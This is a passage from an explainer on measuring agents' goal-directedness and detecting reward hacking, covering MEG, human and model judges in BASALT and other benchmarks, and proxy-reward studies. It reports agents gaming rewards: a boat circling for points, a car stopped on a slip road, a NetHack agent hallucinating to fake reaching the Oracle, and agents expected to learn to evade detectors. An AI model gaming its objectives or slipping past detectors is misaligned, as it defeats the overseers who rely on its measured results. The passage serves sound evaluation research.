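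The remaining symbol, $\pi_\beta$, is an imaginary player who pursues $U$ with competence $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ this player moves at random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. With a negative $\beta$ it avoids the goal. If the game has only one decision, the imaginary player's probabilities are

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a, s])}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a', s])}.$$

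In longer games, the exponent must also account for later moves, and an algorithm called soft value iteration computes it by working backwards from the end of the game. Of all players with the same average utility, $\pi_\beta$ is the most random, which is why the name includes "maximum entropy". Because $\beta$ is chosen to best fit the agent's behaviour, a clumsy agent can still count as pursuing a goal.

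MEG is 0 for random play and at most $n \log |A|$. It does not change if every coin is worth 1,000 points instead of 10. But longer games allow higher values, so values from different games are not comparable.

### A worked example with two goals

Suppose a game has three squares in a row. The agent starts in the middle and moves once, left or right. The exit is at the right end, and a coin is at one end or the other. One candidate goal gives a utility of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for the coin. The agent moves right in 90 percent of games, regardless of where the coin is.

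For the exit goal, the imaginary player who fits best also moves right 90 percent of the time ($\beta \approx 2.2$). With natural logarithms, the MEG is

$$0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.37,$$

out of a possible 0.69. For the coin goal, the result depends on where the coin lies.

| Coin at the left end | Agent moves towards the coin | MEG for the exit | MEG for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
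| Never | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In 1 game out of 10 | 82% | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| In half of games | 50% | 0.37 | 0 |
| Always | 10% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the coin is always at the exit, as in CoinRun's training levels, the same move is best for getting the coin and for reaching the exit, and both goals get the same value. The evaluator therefore needs some games in which the two goals conflict.

The last row shows a different problem, as the agent almost always moves away from the coin, yet its MEG for the coin is as high as when it almost always moved towards it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure does not distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, but they point out that an evaluator can restore the distinction by making MEG negative for agents that do worse than random. The value in the last row would then be −0.37.

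MEG can be read as an amount of evidence. At 0.37 per game, 20 games add up to about 7.4, so the agent's moves are typically about 1,600 times as likely for the player who pursues the exit as for one who plays at random.

### Experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent walks from the top left corner to the goal in the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between the two corners, and wind sometimes blows the agent an extra square upwards. The agent earns 10 for being in the goal, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. They calculated MEG for this reward and also used a neural network to search for the utility function with the highest MEG, in case another goal fitted better.

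In one experiment they widened the goal from one square to four and tested an agent that played perfectly for each version.

| Goal squares | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

All four agents are equally good at their tasks, so MEG doesn't measure skill. The researchers explain that many policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The small rise from three squares to four doesn't fit this explanation. The search does better with the larger goals because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal limited to those squares predicts its moves better.

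The search can also miss the best answer. With one goal square, its results averaged a MEG of 34.3, although the actual reward, which it could have found, has a MEG of 37.8.

The other experiment used agents that made some of their moves at random. With 10 percent random moves, MEG for the actual reward was only 2.4, and with 50 percent it was 0.20. The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 seems far too large for an agent that still plays perfectly nine times out of ten. The cliff probably explains it, because the imaginary player rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas this agent's random moves are as likely to take it over the edge as in any other direction. The search found a goal with a MEG of 26.1 for the same agent, so an evaluator who trusted these numbers might wrongly conclude that the agent was pursuing something other than its reward.

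### What the calculation needs

Computing MEG requires running other policies in the game or having a model of how the game works, so an evaluator cannot do it from recordings alone. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop, but they warn that the calculation may be intractable in games with many more possible states.

The evaluator also has to supply the candidate goals, or at least the features of the game that a goal could involve. If the list omits the agent's goal, MEG may be low even when that goal is very definite. If the list includes the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same state gets the maximum MEG, because a goal of taking exactly those actions predicts its behaviour perfectly.

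Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One of their reasons is that any goal has finer versions, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin instead of just winning it, and the definition doesn't specify which to test. They also argue that the calculation becomes intractable once several agents respond to one another. The opponent in Atari Pong is a fixed program, so an evaluator can treat it as part of the game, but two learning agents would be difficult to evaluate. The first objection is a good reason not to claim that MEG has found an agent's true goal, but an evaluator can still test which of two stated goals better predicts the agent's behaviour, as long as the goals sometimes conflict.

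### Goal-directedness in language-model agents

An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures, including MEG, for not separating ability from effort. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{A - R}{C - R},$$

where $A$ is the agent's average result, $R$ the average result of random play, and $C$ the best average result possible with the agent's level of ability. The formula has the same form as the human-normalised score, but the agent's own estimated best takes the place of the human.

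In one test, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could measure a block when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16 cm, its goal-directedness (GD) is 0.5, because it achieved half the gain over random towers that its measuring ability allows. Most of the models tested, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

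GD measures how fully a model uses its abilities for a stated goal, but not what it does with the rest of its effort. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested whether an object the model didn't need would distract it. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes to a goal square and compared each move with the best available one. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts.

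In the maze without a door, about 97 percent of the model's moves were optimal. Of its mistakes, 75 percent were moves towards the key, which could suggest a second goal, but these mistakes were only about 2 percent of all its moves. In another maze with two equally short routes, the model picked up a useless key on one of them in 67 percent of attempts. The key seems to have attracted the model without replacing its main goal.

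### People as judges: the BASALT competition

Some goals are too vague to write down as a utility function. BASALT, a competition held in 2021 and 2022, set four such tasks in the building game Minecraft: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen in a pair of animals, and build a house. The house had to match the village's style and stand in a suitable place, and the player had to build it without damaging the village. According to the proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the organisers deliberately designed the tasks without reward functions.

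In the 2022 competition, a judge watched recordings of two players attempting the same task and chose the better one or declared a draw (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which presents the data, reports that both players started in the same place and that judges also answered specific questions, such as whether a player had harmed the village. The judges were online workers who had passed a short Minecraft quiz. They had to explain each choice in writing, which helped the organisers discard 417 poor answers. This left 3,049 comparisons from 65 people.

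A system called TrueSkill turned the comparisons into ratings. It keeps an estimate of each player's skill and of how uncertain that estimate is. Winning raises the estimate and losing lowers it, and a new player's rating moves fastest because it is the least certain. The organisers then rescaled the ratings for each task as

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)},$$

where $x$ is a player's rating and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings for that task. The minimum of 1 stops tiny differences from looking large when all the players perform alike.

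| Player | Find a cave | Build a house | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 2.52 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human expert | 1.94 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, first place | 0.31 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second place | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.43 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random play | −1.80 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The humans clearly won. A score of 0 is the average of the players in the comparison, so 0.73 doesn't mean that GoUp was a third as good as a person. It also means that scores from different years are not comparable.

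The judges' answers to the extra questions showed faults that a success rate alone would not. GoUp made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players', but judges rated it poorly on where it put them and how well it photographed them.

Neither year's retrospective reports how often two judges agreed about the same pair of recordings. The judges must have agreed on large differences, or the humans would not have come so far ahead. Small differences are less certain. The top three teams of 2021 averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah, Wang and colleagues think another round of judging might well have reordered them (*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Judges called 80 percent of comparisons a draw in 2021 and between 28 and 44 percent in 2022, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also switched from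 contractors to online workers, so it's unclear which change did more to reduce the number of draws.

### Models as judges

Several recent benchmarks use an AI model as the judge. In *PlaySuite* (2026), a model watches recordings of play and assigns one of five progress levels. Six people rated 60 of the same videos. Their agreement was 0.624 on Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), and adding the model as a seventh rater lowered it only to 0.605. The model was within one level of a human rating in 90.4 percent of comparisons, compared with 93.0 percent for pairs of humans. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a five-point scale, but another model was that close in only 77.3 percent of comparisons.

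How often an automated judge agrees with people depends heavily on what it has access to. The judge in *FlashAdventure* (2025) takes control of an adventure game where the agent stopped and checks whether the agent reached each milestone. It matched human judges with 94 percent accuracy. *BrowserArena* (2025) had models choose between two agents' attempts at web tasks. GPT-4o agreed with people on 68 percent of tasks when it had both recordings and text logs, 79 percent with logs alone, and 48 percent with recordings alone. These figures are rough because there were only 25 tasks. If a log contains the agent's own account of what it is doing, a judge who relies on it may be misled when the agent describes its play too favourably.

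When code can check the result, it may be more reliable than a model watching a video. *SWE-Game* (2026) compared both methods with human labels, though it evaluated games built by AI rather than agents playing them. Checks run in the game had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on working features and the accuracy on defective ones) of about 93 percent, compared with about 78 percent for the video judge.

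These figures measure agreement about progress, milestones or which result was better, not how well a model can tell what an agent is aiming at. BASALT partly shares this limitation, because its judges mainly chose the player who did the task better.

### Costs, blind spots and false signs of purpose

BASALT's 2022 judging took 273 hours and cost $14,849, or just under $5 per usable comparison. Adding an agent means paying for more comparisons, though Milani and colleagues published their recordings so that researchers can compare new agents with the old ones. MEG needs no judges, but computing it for a game like Minecraft would probably be impractical.

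People watching an agent can notice goals that the evaluator didn't think to test. Anyone watching the CoastRunners boat would see it circling the lagoon. An evaluator who calculated MEG only for finishing the race would not learn what the boat was doing instead. But MEG can detect weak preferences that a viewer would miss, such as an agent's slightly greater tendency to follow the exit than the coin. A sensible evaluator would watch recordings first to find candidate goals, then use a calculation or an altered game to choose between them.

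An agent can look purposeful to a judge because it follows a script or copies someone who had a purpose. GoUp built its houses with fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. UniTeam's agent searched recordings of human play for a similar situation and repeated what the person had done. Both methods may produce convincing videos, but a video doesn't show whether the agent would adapt if the plan stopped working. Asking judges which player seems more human-like, as BASALT did, makes this problem worse, because copying people is an easy way to seem human.

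A fixed habit can produce a misleadingly high MEG value. An agent that always moves right gets the maximum value for any goal that is always on the right, even if it can't see the goal. Moving the goal would expose the habit, and putting the house-building agent in an unfamiliar landscape might expose its script.

An agent's aim is harder to judge when it behaves well only because doing so serves some other aim. Arghal and colleagues give this as a reason to look inside the model as well. They recovered a rough map of the maze from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves broadly fitted that map. This is evidence that the agent used the goal's location, but it doesn't by itself show that reaching the goal was its aim.

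## Reporting both measures and reading a gap between them

Watching recordings and altering games takes time, so an evaluator needs to choose which agents and games to examine this way. A gap between points and goal progress is a quick guide, but only if both numbers come from the same play and a reader can tell what counts as high or low on each.

### Producing two comparable numbers

The evaluator should write down the goal measure, with its floor and ceiling, before training any agent. Someone who chooses the measure afterwards can pick the version that favours their agent. In Seaquest, for example, ranking agents by divers picked up could produce a different winner than ranking them by divers delivered.

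Points and progress should be measured in the same episodes, played by the same checkpoint. If the points come from an agent's best checkpoint and the progress from its last, the gap may only reflect a change during training. Such mismatches can reverse a ranking, as Agarwal and colleagues found with CURL and DER. Using the same episodes also shows whether the high-scoring episodes are the ones with good progress.

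The report should give both numbers for each game before any average. Suppose an agent reaches 90 percent of human points and 10 percent of human progress in one game, and the reverse in another. It averages 50 percent on both measures, so the averages show no gap.

Both measures need random and human baselines. For Seaquest, Lu and colleagues' reference table gives the points for random and human play, but no diver counts. The evaluator can get the random diver count by running random play, but has to recruit people to get the human one.

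Both measures also need intervals over training runs (often called seeds). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a result from a single seed as an anecdote. To test whether a gap is real, the evaluator should rescale both measures so that random play is 0 and human play is 1, calculate the gap separately for each run, and compute an interval for the average gap. Checking whether the two original intervals overlap is not enough. With ten games and two measures, comparing two agents takes 20 comparisons, and at the usual 95 percent level about one of them will look like a real difference even if there are none. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, which here means using 99.75 percent intervals.

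When points and progress disagree, the evaluator should watch the episodes with the largest gaps, along with a few chosen at random to show what the agent normally does.

### Four patterns and what to check next

Below, "high" means close to or above human play, and "low" means close to random play. Many agents will fall in between, so the evaluator should set the cut-offs in advance.

**If both measures are high**, the agent can do the task in the game as tested. It may still be pursuing a stand-in that coincides with the goal, as in CoinRun, or the progress measure may share a fault with the score. The next step is to alter the game so that the goal and the suspected stand-in no longer coincide.

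**If both measures are low**, the agent probably lacks skill, perhaps because training was too short or because rewards were too rare to find, as in Private Eye. The result is then very little evidence about its aim. The evaluator should first have a person or a simple program play a few episodes to check that the progress counter works. It then makes sense to train the agent for longer and measure again, because a gap may appear only once the agent is skilled enough to exploit a difference between the score and the goal.

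**A high score with low progress** is the pattern of the CoastRunners boat and of agents that stay on NetHack's upper levels to collect points. It may also mean that the progress measure missed a legitimate route to the goal or that the time limit ended the game too early. The recordings should show whether either happened. The evaluator can then list where the agent's points came from and compare its total with that of a player who pursues the goal. If the goal-seeking player earns fewer points, the game gives more points for something else, and further training will probably not help. If that player earns more, the agent has learned a habit that also lowers its score, like the River Raid agent that shot the fuel it needed.

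**Low score, high progress.** The agent may be skipping optional points, as some NetHack experts do and as an agent in Kangaroo does when it climbs without boxing monkeys. This is good play if the goal is to finish. But the agent may also make progress that doesn't lead to the goal, for example when a submarine picks up divers and then loses them. Or it may have trained on the quantity being measured, as the NEXUS agents partly did. The evaluator should check whether the agent completes the goal, not just the steps towards it, with a measure that was not used in training.

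### Why agreement among weak agents can mislead

Reporting only points is risky if later agents are more skilled, even when points and progress have risen together across all the agents tested so far. The table shows eight invented agents, in order of skill, in a boat race whose targets reappear.

| Agent | Points | Course completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 30 |
| 3 | 300 | 25 |
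| 4 | 400 | 50 |
| 5 | 600 | 90 |
| 6 | 800 | 50 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 65 |
| 8 | 1,200 | 10 |

Agents 1 to 4 steer badly and hit new targets only by getting further round the course, so their points and progress have a correlation of 0.90. Agents 5 to 8 steer well enough to turn back for targets that have reappeared, and their correlation is −0.87. Choosing the agent with the most points selects a good racer when only agents 1 to 5 are available, but selects one of the two worst once agent 8 is available. The correlation across all eight agents is 0.20, which hides both trends, so the evaluator should plot progress against points.

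Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this kind of reversal in four simulations: motorway traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on nine proxy rewards, each an imperfect stand-in for the intended objective, and then measured the true reward, which is based on the objective itself. To vary the agents' capability, they changed the number of network parameters by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand.

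| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | True reward as networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No fall |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near a merge | Sudden fall |
| COVID | Penalises health costs too little | No fall |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Sudden fall |
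| Riverraid | Penalises movement too little | No fall |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | No fall |
| Diabetes | Uses health risk instead of cost | Fall, but not a sudden one |

The traffic simulation shows how a sudden fall can happen. When the reward was average speed, small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the slip road instead. The many cars already on the motorway then moved faster, so average speed rose, but the waiting car's passengers never got to work. Testing only the smaller networks would have given little warning of this change.

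Whether the true reward falls can depend on how an agent becomes more capable. In Riverraid, using a larger network did not lower the true reward with either proxy. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on the proxy that penalised movement too little, the true reward at first rose along with the proxy reward and then fell. An evaluator who had varied only the size of the network would have considered this proxy safe. In one traffic experiment, agents that could adjust their acceleration more precisely also earned less true reward, though their proxy reward was about the same.

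The other Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the researchers used the game score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, and both rewards rose together. But some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running. These agents survived without playing, which would show up as a low game score.

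Some of the five falls in true reward depend on what the researchers counted as the true objective. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who has to watch their spending. That looks more like a disagreement about priorities than an exploited loophole. The stopped car is a more convincing example of a loophole, because hardly anyone who asked for faster traffic would want it.

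Pan and colleagues also calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward across 30 episodes of the same agent. It was clearly positive in most cases, even where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. Only the traffic proxy based on average speed gave a negative correlation. An agent's best episodes can be best on both measures even when the agent earns less true reward on average than a less capable one. An evaluator should therefore compare agents at several levels of skill as well as episodes of one agent.

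### Defining reward hacking by correlation

Later work built a definition on this breakdown. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. They call a reward $\tilde{R}$ a correlated proxy for the true reward $R$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R}(s,a)-\tilde{J}_{\text{base}}}{\tilde{\sigma}}\cdot\frac{R(s,a)-J_{\text{base}}}{\sigma}\right]=r>0.$$

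The formula is an ordinary correlation coefficient, with the average taken over the states $s$ and actions $a$ that occur under the base policy. $\tilde{J}_{\text{base}}$ and $J_{\text{base}}$ are the base policy's average proxy and true rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and $\tilde{\sigma}$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

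The condition on correlation excludes rewards that were never sensible. If designers rewarded the exact opposite of what they wanted, the result would be bad, but nobody would call it hacking. The base policy sets a threshold, so an agent that does moderately well but not optimally does not count as a hacker. Under an earlier definition, which Laidlaw and colleagues discuss, a proxy was safe only if it equalled the true reward up to scaling, and almost no practical reward meets that standard.

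They tested the definition on the traffic, COVID and diabetes simulations, on a language model trained from human preferences, and on a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The grid world's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better throughout.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy, kept near base policy | Trained on true reward |
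|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet training on the proxy alone gave a worse result than not training at all. The agents in the fourth column were penalized for reaching situations that rarely arise under the base policy, where there is no reason to expect the correlation to hold, and they all did better than the base policy. These results may somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit, because the table shows each method at its best penalty strength, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward could not choose the strength that way.

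The definition applies naturally to games, with human play as the base policy. People racing in CoastRunners hit targets as they go round the course, so their points and progress should correlate. The boat in the lagoon makes less progress than they do, so it counts as reward hacking. It might not count if random play were the base policy, since a boat steered at random probably doesn't finish the race either. In the invented example, agent 8 is a reward hacker if agent 4 is the base policy, but not if agent 1 is.

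The definition also works less well for real agents, which rarely earn as much of the proxy as possible. An agent that trained on points and learned almost nothing will make less progress than people do, so it counts as a hacker even though it is just bad at the game. PPO in Seaquest would qualify despite its very low score. An evaluator can avoid this by also requiring that the agent earn more points than the base policy.

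### When the game score is the measure to trust

The game score is not, in general, the less trustworthy of the two measures. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score as a reward, and blacked it out on the screen. The agents started from recordings of expert play. An annotator then compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a neural network called a reward model learned to predict which clip the annotator would prefer. Its output served as the agent's reward. In most experiments the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points, so the agent's intended goal was to increase the game score.

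To test the reward models, the researchers froze finished ones from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. This test revealed the agent that stayed at the top of the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* explains why the ladder attracts the agent. The agent can collect the key only once but can return to the top rung repeatedly, so even a modest reward for being there adds up to more than the key is worth. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which suggests that the model also rewarded near misses.

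When the annotator kept labelling new clips during training, Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation of this kind. As soon as an agent began to use a loophole, clips of it appeared among those the annotator labelled, and the reward model learned to assign them lower reward. In some of these runs, the game score still dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose.

A gap between learned reward and game score can appear even when the reward model is right. Human annotators in Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized the agent for dying, which the game score does not do, and this made the agent passive. If the annotators' wishes were the goal, the game score would be the imperfect proxy, so the evaluator has to decide which measure to trust before looking at the gap.

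### Training on the progress measure

An evaluator who finds a good goal-progress measure may be tempted to train agents on it. That can produce better agents but, as with NEXUS, it weakens the measure as evidence. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), which is about systems trained from human preferences, describes the problem by splitting an imperfect reward into two parts:

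$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is what people really want, $s$ is something else that happens to earn reward, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Training raises $r$, and it can do so through $s$ alone. For an agent trained on pick-ups in Seaquest, $q$ would be divers delivered and $s$ divers picked up and then lost. The paper includes an example in which training lowers the rate of acceptable results even though the reward had looked like a good predictor beforehand.

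The NetHack Learning Environment includes a task of reaching the Oracle, which counts as complete when the Oracle's symbol appears in a cell next to the agent. Agents rewarded for passing this check, along with another reward derived from a language model's preferences, learned to pass it without going to the Oracle's level. They made their character hallucinate beside a monster, so that the monster's appearance kept changing, and waited until it looked like the Oracle. The researchers discovered this by watching the agents play. A record of the deepest dungeon level each agent reached would also have revealed it.

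Choosing agents by their progress has similar effects even if no agent trains on it. This is partly due to luck. If 20 checkpoints all complete 50 percent of a course on average, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the 20 will typically appear to complete about 59 percent. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes removes this overestimate. Retesting does not help if the checkpoint scored best by exploiting a fault in the measure, because it will exploit the fault again.

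The evaluator needs a held-out measure, one that nobody uses to train agents, choose model checkpoints or adjust settings. It should also fail in different ways from the measure used in training. If agents train on the number of checkpoints passed in a race, the share of races finished is a reasonable choice, because passing the same checkpoint repeatedly does not raise it. A second count taken from the same faulty variable would have the same fault.

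Held-out measures become less reliable with repeated use. If developers check one after every experiment and keep the version that did best, they are selecting on it, even though it never enters the reward. They can slow this down by consulting it only for final results, or by leaving it with someone outside the project, and they should report how often they have used it. Automated detectors of bad behaviour have the same problem. Pan and colleagues warn that agents will learn to get past such detectors once training includes them. They tested several that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, and each did little or no better than chance on at least one task.

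The "true" reward in an experiment may be reliable only because no agent has trained on it. For their language-model test, Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. They left out the usual comparison with an agent trained on the true reward because they had found that, with enough optimisation, an agent could exploit the larger model too.
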